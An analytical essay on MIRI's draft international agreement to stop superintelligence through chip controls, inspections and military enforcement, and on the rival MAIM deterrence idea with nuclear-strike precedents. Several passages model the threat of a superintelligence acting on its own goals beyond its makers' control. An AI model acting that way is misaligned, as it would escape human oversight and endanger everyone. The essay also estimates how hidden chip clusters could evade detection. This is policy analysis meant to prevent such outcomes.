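Companies train the strongest AI models on specialised chips, which can't be copied like software and which very few factories can make. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft international agreement that would use control of those chips to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The draft is unusually specific about countries that stay outside. Members would offer them reasons to join, refuse to sell them chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb their data centres.

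### Limits on training, chips and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. They count arithmetic operations because a developer can estimate these before training starts, whereas nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. The draft has three bands:

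- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must hand over their code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal. For further training of models that already exist, the ceiling is 10²³.

A run of 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Some well-known models took more operations, including R1, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using R1 and other existing models, and the coalition's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Miotti (2023) proposed the same ceiling before the draft, in *An international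 treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

The draft would also treat anyone who trains above the limits without permission as trying, in law, to build superintelligence, so its enforcers would not have to prove what a developer intended.

Members would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and move it into a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but they would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

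Limits on chips alone would not stay effective, because better training methods let a smaller cluster train an equally capable model. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, allow training across many sites, or improve AI chips. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host the prohibited part of this work.

### Control by two governments

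An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first and perhaps only members. Each would have a veto, and the council alone could amend the text for everyone. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two MIRI researchers. It had a council of 15 that decided most questions by majority. The newer arrangement is faster and better reflects which countries hold power, but it gives other countries much less reason to see the rules as their own.

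The consensus rule also lets the United States and China each block inspections of its own territory, where inspections matter most. A member could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, but only if the council approved the inspection by consensus. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to also rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to pass them everything it learned.

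A member could leave after 12 months' notice, twice as long as under the landmine ban. During that year it would have to give up or disable all its registered clusters and its chip-making machines. A government that left in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, citing North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest stronger options, such as switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's chips. Without such measures, the notice period would protect the other members only while inspectors stayed on site, because a large cluster could break the training limit in an afternoon.

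### Why one defector could be enough

Four states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have nuclear weapons: India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The treaty still has a fairly good reputation, because many more states might have nuclear weapons without it. A superintelligence agreement with the same record would have failed four times, and Scher and colleagues believe a single failure could kill everyone.

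A superintelligence would act on its own goals, whereas a nuclear weapon does nothing until someone decides to use it, and its owner has to fear retaliation. Developers train a model with an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably set the model's goals or read them from those numbers. If the goals were wrong, the country that built the system would be no safer than its enemies. That country might also build a superintelligence by accident, since nobody knows how much training it would take.

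If this is right, some of the usual responses to an outsider are of little use. Matching the outsider would mean building a second superintelligence. Protection may come too late, because Scher and colleagues expect such a system to invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for. The threat of retaliation might deter a government that understood the danger, but one that trusted its own engineers might think superintelligence worth the risk. The draft relies on the remaining responses, supply denial and pre-emption.

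The argument depends on how likely developers are to lose control of a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at every task. MIRI is far more pessimistic. Even if a superintelligence obeyed its makers, a lone defector would alarm everyone else, because the defector might gain overwhelming power. But a rival that believed a superintelligence would obey it would probably want to build one first, and the draft is meant to stop that race.

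An agreement with too few members might achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not restrain anyone else, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. MIRI adds that a partial agreement could make things worse, because careful countries would slow down while reckless ones kept going. Researchers could move to countries outside the agreement, and members could secretly send forbidden work there.

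### What non-parties would face

Under the draft, only members may own or run AI chips in significant quantities. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. A non-party would also need the coalition's permission to buy any other chip of the 28-nanometre generation or later, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Its companies could at first rent computing time in members' data centres, monitored by inspectors, but members could withdraw this access.

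In return for joining, a country could use AI chips under supervision. MIRI also proposes technical help for poorer countries and a share of the coalition's computing power for socially useful work. The founding members would pay most of the early cost of monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, partly because firms there could undercut companies that had to pay for compliance. Members could then impose sanctions and visa bans.

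If a non-party still appeared to be building superintelligence, a member could take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft requires credible evidence and a proportionate response. Members must first try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. The attacker must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The same measures apply to a member that breaks the rules and to a state that has withdrawn.

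A member would not need permission before attacking. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it works by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The review would therefore mainly restrain smaller members.

Members would also promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but that promise would not bind a non-party under attack. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition against an urgent common threat, and calls the more familiar comparison with nuclear non-proliferation inadequate. The military comparison makes it clearer that a non-party could be attacked.

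### From chips to total computation

The total computation in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the running time in seconds. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in a low-precision format. Scher and colleagues assume it achieves half of this in practice, or about 10¹⁵.

Suppose a hidden project runs 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds:

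1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ = 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 2.6 times the legal maximum, and the project would have passed the limit on the twelfth day. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $31 million, which almost any government and some criminal groups could afford. Scher and colleagues give the corresponding times for clusters of other sizes and say how hard they think each would be to find.

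| H100 chips | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | possibly quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | challenging |

A project that broke the limit would still be far from building a superintelligence, since models such as R1 already exceed it. MIRI's *Summary* notes that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to use more than 10²⁵ operations. The hidden project would need about four months to reach 10²⁵ and more than three years to reach 10²⁶. The limit therefore leaves a useful margin, as long as training methods do not improve.

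### Finding hidden chips

Monitoring chips that inspectors already know about is the easier part. Inspectors can live on site, install tamper-evident cameras, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The layers that depend on people could start soonest.

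One fairly simple check relies on the fact that training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while running it to answer users' questions in text requires much less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests connecting a group of perhaps 128 chips to other chips only through a link too slow for training. If no check gives enough assurance, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off.

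Undeclared chips are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that detecting them is the part of an agreement that would fail first as dangerous projects got smaller. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. An H100 draws 700 watts, so a cluster of 1,000 would need 0.7 megawatts plus cooling, which an ordinary industrial building might also use.

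Public information about AI chips has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located the buildings that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. A secret project with 1% of those 3.36 million chips could reach 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours if the chips were as fast as H100s. Governments could do considerably better than Epoch AI at finding chips, because it looked only for large sites and had no spies or legal power to demand sales records.

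Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Few companies make or sell the chips, and even a secret government project has probably bought most of its stock from a supplier with records. Tracking chips also helps against a project that spreads its work over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that the draft's original definition of a cluster made such a project too easy, because it limited processing speed but not memory. MIRI added a memory limit, which by its estimate nearly doubles the cost of cheating this way and requires five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from smaller experiments, so the real figures could be quite different.

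MIRI argues that a scattered project would need tens of thousands of sites, and that some of the technicians who visited them would talk. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum and protection for their families. This is reasonable, but no insider exposed the huge Soviet germ weapons programme to the West until 1989. Technicians who believed the project might kill their own children would have a stronger motive to speak than the Soviet insiders had, if their government let them learn what they were working on.

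More unusual hiding places look less promising. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s could in principle operate under the sea, but that large training runs currently need too much hands-on maintenance for this to be practical. Underwater microphones and satellite images of the construction work would also have a fair chance of revealing it.

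The draft gives inspectors no right to enter a non-party's data centres or interview its engineers, so most of the best methods are unavailable. The coalition would have to rely on satellites, trade records, intercepted messages and defectors. The evidence would therefore be weakest for the countries that members might have to decide whether to attack. Such evidence can be misleading, as it was about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

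### What American chip controls suggest

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Scher and colleagues consider US export controls an especially relevant precedent, and report that the controls now cover chips and chip-making machines and apply to dozens of countries.

Supply denial has a good chance of working because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three companies dominate the special memory that the processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could at present build a secret factory for leading AI chips. Scher and colleagues add that China has its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips, and list Huawei among the main manufacturers.

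Smuggling has been a serious weakness. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally, though they do not explain where the figures come from. The wide range suggests that little is known about the scale of smuggling. Even the lower number would be enough for a hundred clusters like the example above.

China has also managed with fewer chips than its American competitors. DeepSeek's V3 model, which was close to the best in the world in August 2025 according to Scher and colleagues, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A thousand H100s could do that in five weeks. The best open model for hacking tasks, also Chinese, is only months behind the best closed ones. The controls may have slowed China's progress or made it more expensive, but they have not stopped China from competing.

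This record counts less against the draft because China would be inside the coalition. China has had the most reason to buy smuggled chips and is the only country close to having a rival supply chain, but under the treaty it would help enforce the controls. A smaller non-party would find it much harder to replace chips it could not buy. However, the smuggled chips would then be inside a member state, with no reliable record of where they went, and the United States would have to trust China to find and declare them all. An American government would probably find that harder to accept than any rule about non-parties.

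Broad export bans also hurt people who have nothing to do with weapons. Baker and colleagues point out that American controls block harmless uses of chips along with military ones, and suggest that the United States could sell more chips if it could verify how buyers used them. The draft treaty offers any country that joins the same exchange of chips for verification.

### Trade limits in the chemical weapons treaty

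The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also bars its 193 parties from transferring chemical weapons "directly or indirectly" to anyone, including non-parties. It requires them to control the production, transfer and use of listed chemicals that can go into such weapons.

The draft goes much further than the chemical treaty, which concentrates on weapons and a list of dangerous ingredients. It would control nearly every modern processor that a non-party wanted to import. A closer equivalent in chemistry would be a rule requiring a country outside the treaty to get permission to buy most industrial chemicals. Such a rule would put great pressure on the country to join, but it would also harm hospitals and schools there and give the government a genuine grievance.

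Enforcement should be easier for AI chips, at least for now, because only a handful of companies make them and a large training run needs thousands. The draft has no equivalent of the chemical treaty's promise of protective equipment, because its drafters do not believe any equipment would protect a country from a superintelligence.

### A threshold that erodes

Any fixed limit on computation weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years from now, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. A training run that now needs 10,000 chips, which satellites could find, would need only about 120 after four years.

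Progress may well be faster. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match existing models might be falling by a factor of 60 a year. If so, after one year a training run at the legal limit would match one of 6 × 10²⁵ operations today. Single discoveries can also cause sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

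MIRI hopes that non-parties' chips will wear out, but better methods could also offset that loss. Suppose an outsider loses a fifth of its chips each year and cannot replace them. If methods improve threefold over the same year, the remaining chips can do 2.4 times as much useful work as the full stock did at the start.

The drafters' main answer is the ban on research. They estimate that only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of many of them. The head of the technical body could also lower the limits immediately, but the council would have to agree to keep them lower after 30 days. These measures could slow progress inside the coalition, but the ban would not legally bind researchers in a non-party. The draft would only forbid members to help them.

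AI systems that do research are a growing problem for this plan. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. By the end of 2026, models were doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. The draft lets people keep using existing models, so an agreement made now would have to monitor how they are used as well as what anyone trains. Scher and colleagues had warned that such monitoring would be more invasive and might become impossible if governments waited too long.

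Some researchers who also want to slow AI down object that the research ban would hold back AI safety work, because the most useful experiments need strong models. The drafters reply that nobody has a convincing plan for using such models to make AI safe, and that relying on such a plan would be an irresponsible gamble. Which side is right depends on whether people can safely control models somewhat stronger than today's, and the draft would bar anyone from building those models to find out.

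### Great powers, concentrated control and the risk of war

The most immediate objection to the treaty is that the United States and China will not agree to it. Both declined to sign even the non-binding A Coruña declaration. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough to agree in 2025, but expect this to change if leaders understand the danger. MIRI adds that many policies lack political support until a crisis or a near miss suddenly produces it.

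The draft also sets out smaller steps that could come first. The two governments might begin by promising not to use AI to attack power grids and hospitals, then open direct lines between officials and tell each other about large training runs in advance. They would test inspections together before accepting any limits. These steps would be useful even without the full agreement, because each government would learn more about the other's chips while it was still possible to count them.

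Critics also fear that the agreement would concentrate too much power. It would let two governments decide who may own advanced chips, which research is legal and which countries are a threat. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with almost no public oversight. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. If it is distant or impossible, the world would have accepted far-reaching surveillance to prevent something that was not going to happen soon, or at all. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The draft does neither, since it covers clusters of 17 chips and lets a single member attack.

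The most serious objection is that enforcing the treaty could start a war. MIRI argues that the draft is a way to avoid one. Frightened governments might attack a superintelligence project even without a treaty, it argues, and inspections, sanctions and a formal way to settle disputes give them other options to try first. Scher and colleagues openly provide for military action so that non-parties know what to expect, and they count on this warning to make attacks rare.

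The warning would be credible against a small country with one large data centre. It would be much less credible against Russia, or any other nuclear power that stayed outside, because bombing its data centres could lead to the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent. The draft treaty therefore relies on persuading every country with many advanced chips to join, mostly through trade. Russia is already under heavy sanctions and still obtains American computing modules for its drones, so trade might not be enough to persuade it. If it wasn't, the coalition would have to rely on keeping Russia short of data-centre chips, and on finding out in time if that failed.

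## Sabotage and air strikes against a forbidden programme

MIRI's draft treaty on superintelligence would let its members bomb a non-party's data centres as a last resort. Eight months before MIRI published it, three American writers proposed that governments rely on much the same threat without a treaty. Governments have already made pre-emptive attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Syria seems to have given up its programme after one air raid, but Iraq restarted its own in secret. Iran's attackers went to war with it again eight months after bombing its enrichment plants.

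### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's project as it approaches superintelligence, fearing for its own survival if the rival uses the system to dominate everyone or loses control of it. If every government expects such sabotage, each has little reason to try for dominance.

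They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A government using MAIM would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down.

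Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had already suggested bombing data centres in a 2023 TIME article. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes his statement that countries in a moratorium on advanced AI should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted countries to reach an agreement first and back it up with force, whereas MAIM starts with the threat and its supporters hope that agreements will follow.

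The threat can prevent a bid for dominance only under four conditions:

- Rivals can see the project and tell when it is becoming dangerous.
- They can damage it badly enough before it succeeds.
- The government behind the project believes that they will attack.
- The attack does not start a wider war.

### Objections and replies

AI improves in small steps, with no single visible event like a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that anyone could say which step justifies an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a threshold, which the proposal calls an intelligence recursion, where thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. MIRI objects that companies approach this point gradually, and that it comes so late that rivals would have little time to react. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading companies,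 so a foreign government would have to judge when AI was doing all of it.

MIRI also points out that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal suggests.

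Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. But a forbidden AI programme would be harder to detect than a national blackout, because a government may never learn what is running inside a rival's data centre.

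Even a visible project may be hard to stop. Developers monitor training and can restore an earlier copy if someone corrupts a model. They can also rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, reports that in war games the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both sides carried on more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which sabotage or air strikes halted AI development, though the sample was small.

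A little mathematics shows why slowing a project may not be enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike pays only if

πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, V is the value of success, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of trying. Nuclear deterrence works because π is tiny and D is enormous. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains an AI race, because the winner would dominate everyone else and nobody could retaliate.

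MAIM tries to supply the missing deterrent by attacking earlier. The same formula applies if π is the chance that a project survives sabotage. Suppose V is 100 and I is 5. If the saboteurs only stop the project, D is zero, and the project is worth attempting unless sabotage works more than 95% of the time. If they would also damage other targets, raising D to 50, sabotage needs to work only 63% of the time to deter the project. MIRI likewise argues that when the prize is world dominance, a delay is too small a penalty, so the threat has to include wider punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

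Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the methods that alarm its rivals most. This is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody would dare to race.

The threat is hardest to believe between great powers. In 2018 the United States said that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would take an enormous risk by sabotaging an American project. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In 2025 he and two colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Better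 cybersecurity could make this worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that MAIM at least gives governments graduated responses and a reason to talk. They are right that frightened governments might attack without any doctrine, but this does not show that announcing such attacks in advance makes them safer, particularly when the mildest attacks are also the least likely to stop a project.

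In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney made three rough estimates, all of them personal judgments. The first was a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gave a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Delaney multiplied the three to get about 25%, and described this as the chance that the dynamic slows AI by six months or more. However, on Delaney's own definitions the first two steps are enough for a six-month delay, so that chance should be 42%, while 25% is the chance of both a delay and the United States backing down.

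The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Supporters of MAIM want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, because a heavily fortified one would frighten rivals into attacking early. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, and to exchange promises with China not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and that MAIM makes striking first the official policy. Mazarr's alternative assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no government faces sudden defeat. If it instead develops over just a few months, governments will find it hard to keep a promise not to attack.

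### Iraq and Syria

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts", so attacks on nuclear programmes are a fair test of the idea. In the best-known early attack, on 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said Iraq would have used it to make plutonium for bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

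Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but it did not give up on nuclear weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a slower and more difficult route. Within a decade Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb, and it took the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed to end the work. The length of the delay is uncertain because it depends on whether Iraq could have taken plutonium from Osirak without inspectors noticing. If it could, the raid may have kept Saddam Hussein from having a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Otherwise, the raid mainly replaced a reactor that inspectors could visit with a programme they did not know about.

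Israel destroyed a second reactor, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. Syria had nearly finished building it in secret, with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it because American intelligence agencies, although sure it was a reactor, had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Syria cleared the site and denied that it had been nuclear. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, judged that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

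As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried again, which makes this the most successful of the attacks. It helped that Syria depended on a foreign supplier, and that Israel did not confirm the raid until 2018, so President Bashar al-Assad could avoid retaliating without public humiliation. But a civil war broke out in 2011 and the Islamic State later seized the area, so the war may partly explain why Syria did not try again.

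In both cases the attackers had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material. An attack on AI development has no comparable deadline.

After 1981, Israel said that it would not let an enemy obtain weapons of mass destruction. The warning was about as believable as such a warning can be, because Israel had just shown that it meant it. Syria and Iran pursued nuclear programmes anyway, but hid more of their work. Libya did give up its nuclear programme in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, though years of sanctions and negotiation also contributed.

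### Stuxnet and the wars with Iran

Stuxnet was a malicious computer program that damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most specialists attribute it to the United States and Israel. It disabled about 1,000 centrifuges, which MIRI estimates was roughly 11% of those it could have reached. Some American officials privately estimated that it delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years, but Iran replaced the machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout. Stuxnet met the fourth condition for MAIM because it did not start a war, but it did too little damage to meet the second.

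In twelve days of bombing in June 2025, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A leaked early American assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, but the Pentagon later put it at one to two years.

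The bombing left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks began, and has never let inspectors see it. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). It has also lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons. By the agency's usual measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In June 2026 the agency said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

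On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The fighting spread much further this time, with Iran firing drones and missiles at the Gulf states in response, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. Associated Press' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump gave Iran's nuclear ambitions as a major reason for the war, while insisting that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" its nuclear programme.

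In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the bombed sites. This is good evidence about places that satellites can watch, but it provides little information about the missing uranium or a possible hidden plant. Nobody outside Iran can therefore say whether the programme has stopped or continues in secret.

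Iran may also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). In November the head of parliament's national security committee said members would pass the bill quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported. If Iran leaves, the attacks will have helped turn a member that broke some rules into a non-member with no duty to admit inspectors.

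Attackers who gain only a delay have to be ready to attack again. If each attack delays a programme by two years, holding it back for ten years takes five attacks. If each attack has a 10% chance of starting a wider war, the chance that at least one does is about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

### North Korea, which nobody bombed

In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded spent fuel, from which it could extract plutonium, from its reactor at Yongbyon. The American defence secretary, William Perry, had plans for an air strike and was confident that it would destroy the reactor. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, South Korea's capital, and American commanders estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, opposed an attack. The United States could see the project and could have damaged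 it in time, but an attack would probably have started a war with too many casualties.

The former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and an agreement that October froze the production of plutonium. The freeze lasted about eight years, several times longer than the delay the Pentagon estimated from the 2025 strikes on Iran. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which the freeze did not cover, and the agreement collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

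Attacking North Korea looked even less attractive in 2003 than in 1994. The North's artillery was still there, the United States was about to invade Iraq, and American intelligence believed that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs in places it could not identify. SIPRI estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 warheads, so an attacker would now also have to expect nuclear retaliation. In 1964, the United States had also considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but decided against it shortly before China's first test.

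North Korea is working on AI-equipped drones. In March 2025 its state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones using AI and had called AI and unmanned weapons a top priority. Kim attended more drone tests that September. State media published photographs of drones hitting targets, but photographs cannot show whether software selected the targets or only steered the drones towards targets that people had chosen. Nobody outside the country has publicly examined one of these drones. In June 2025 Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, said that Russia was helping North Korea to start making Shahed-type drones.

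Pre-emption makes little sense against North Korea's small drones. The North can assemble them in many places, and an attack on any of those sites would risk war with a nuclear power, so South Korea will have to rely mainly on interceptors, jamming and other protection.

### How data centres differ from reactors

In some ways a data centre is an easier target than a nuclear plant. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the centres used for the most advanced AI are so large, and give off so much heat, that developers cannot easily put them underground. Iran, by contrast, built its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain. A data centre also needs a constant supply of electricity and cooling, so an attack on either can shut it down even if most of its chips survive.

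The trained model is much harder to destroy because it is a set of files, and its owner can keep copies in several countries. Iran's enriched uranium also seems to have outlasted the buildings that produced it, but Iran cannot duplicate uranium. Destroying a data centre can therefore delay the next model but may not stop an existing one, which can run on far fewer chips than its training took. An attacker would have to strike before training finished, without knowing exactly what the finished model could do.

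Better training methods would also shorten the delay. If methods improved threefold a year, as assumed for the draft treaty, a programme that lost 11% of its chips, the share of centrifuges Natanz lost to Stuxnet, could make up the loss in under six weeks without replacing any. A programme that lost 90% would need about two years, or about seven months if methods improved sixtyfold a year, as MIRI has suggested they might.

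Denying an outsider replacement chips could make the damage last longer, leaving it in a position closer to Syria's than to Iraq's. But this works only if the attackers know where most of its chips are. Even with a treaty, inspectors would struggle to find a project built from smuggled chips, and attackers would have the same trouble locating it to bomb.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

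Wildeford and Delaney wrote in April 2025 that people regarded firing missiles at data centres as "beyond the pale". On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

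The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates. Cloud companies separate zones so that one accident is unlikely to disable more than one of them. If each zone had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given month, at least two would fail in the same month about once in 3,400 months. That estimate does not apply when an attacker targets all the zones on the same morning, because the failures are no longer independent.

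*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war* (Kahn, 2026) reports that outages from the strikes affected banking and payments. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that they also disrupted food delivery, ride-sharing and business software. The American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but it has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work.

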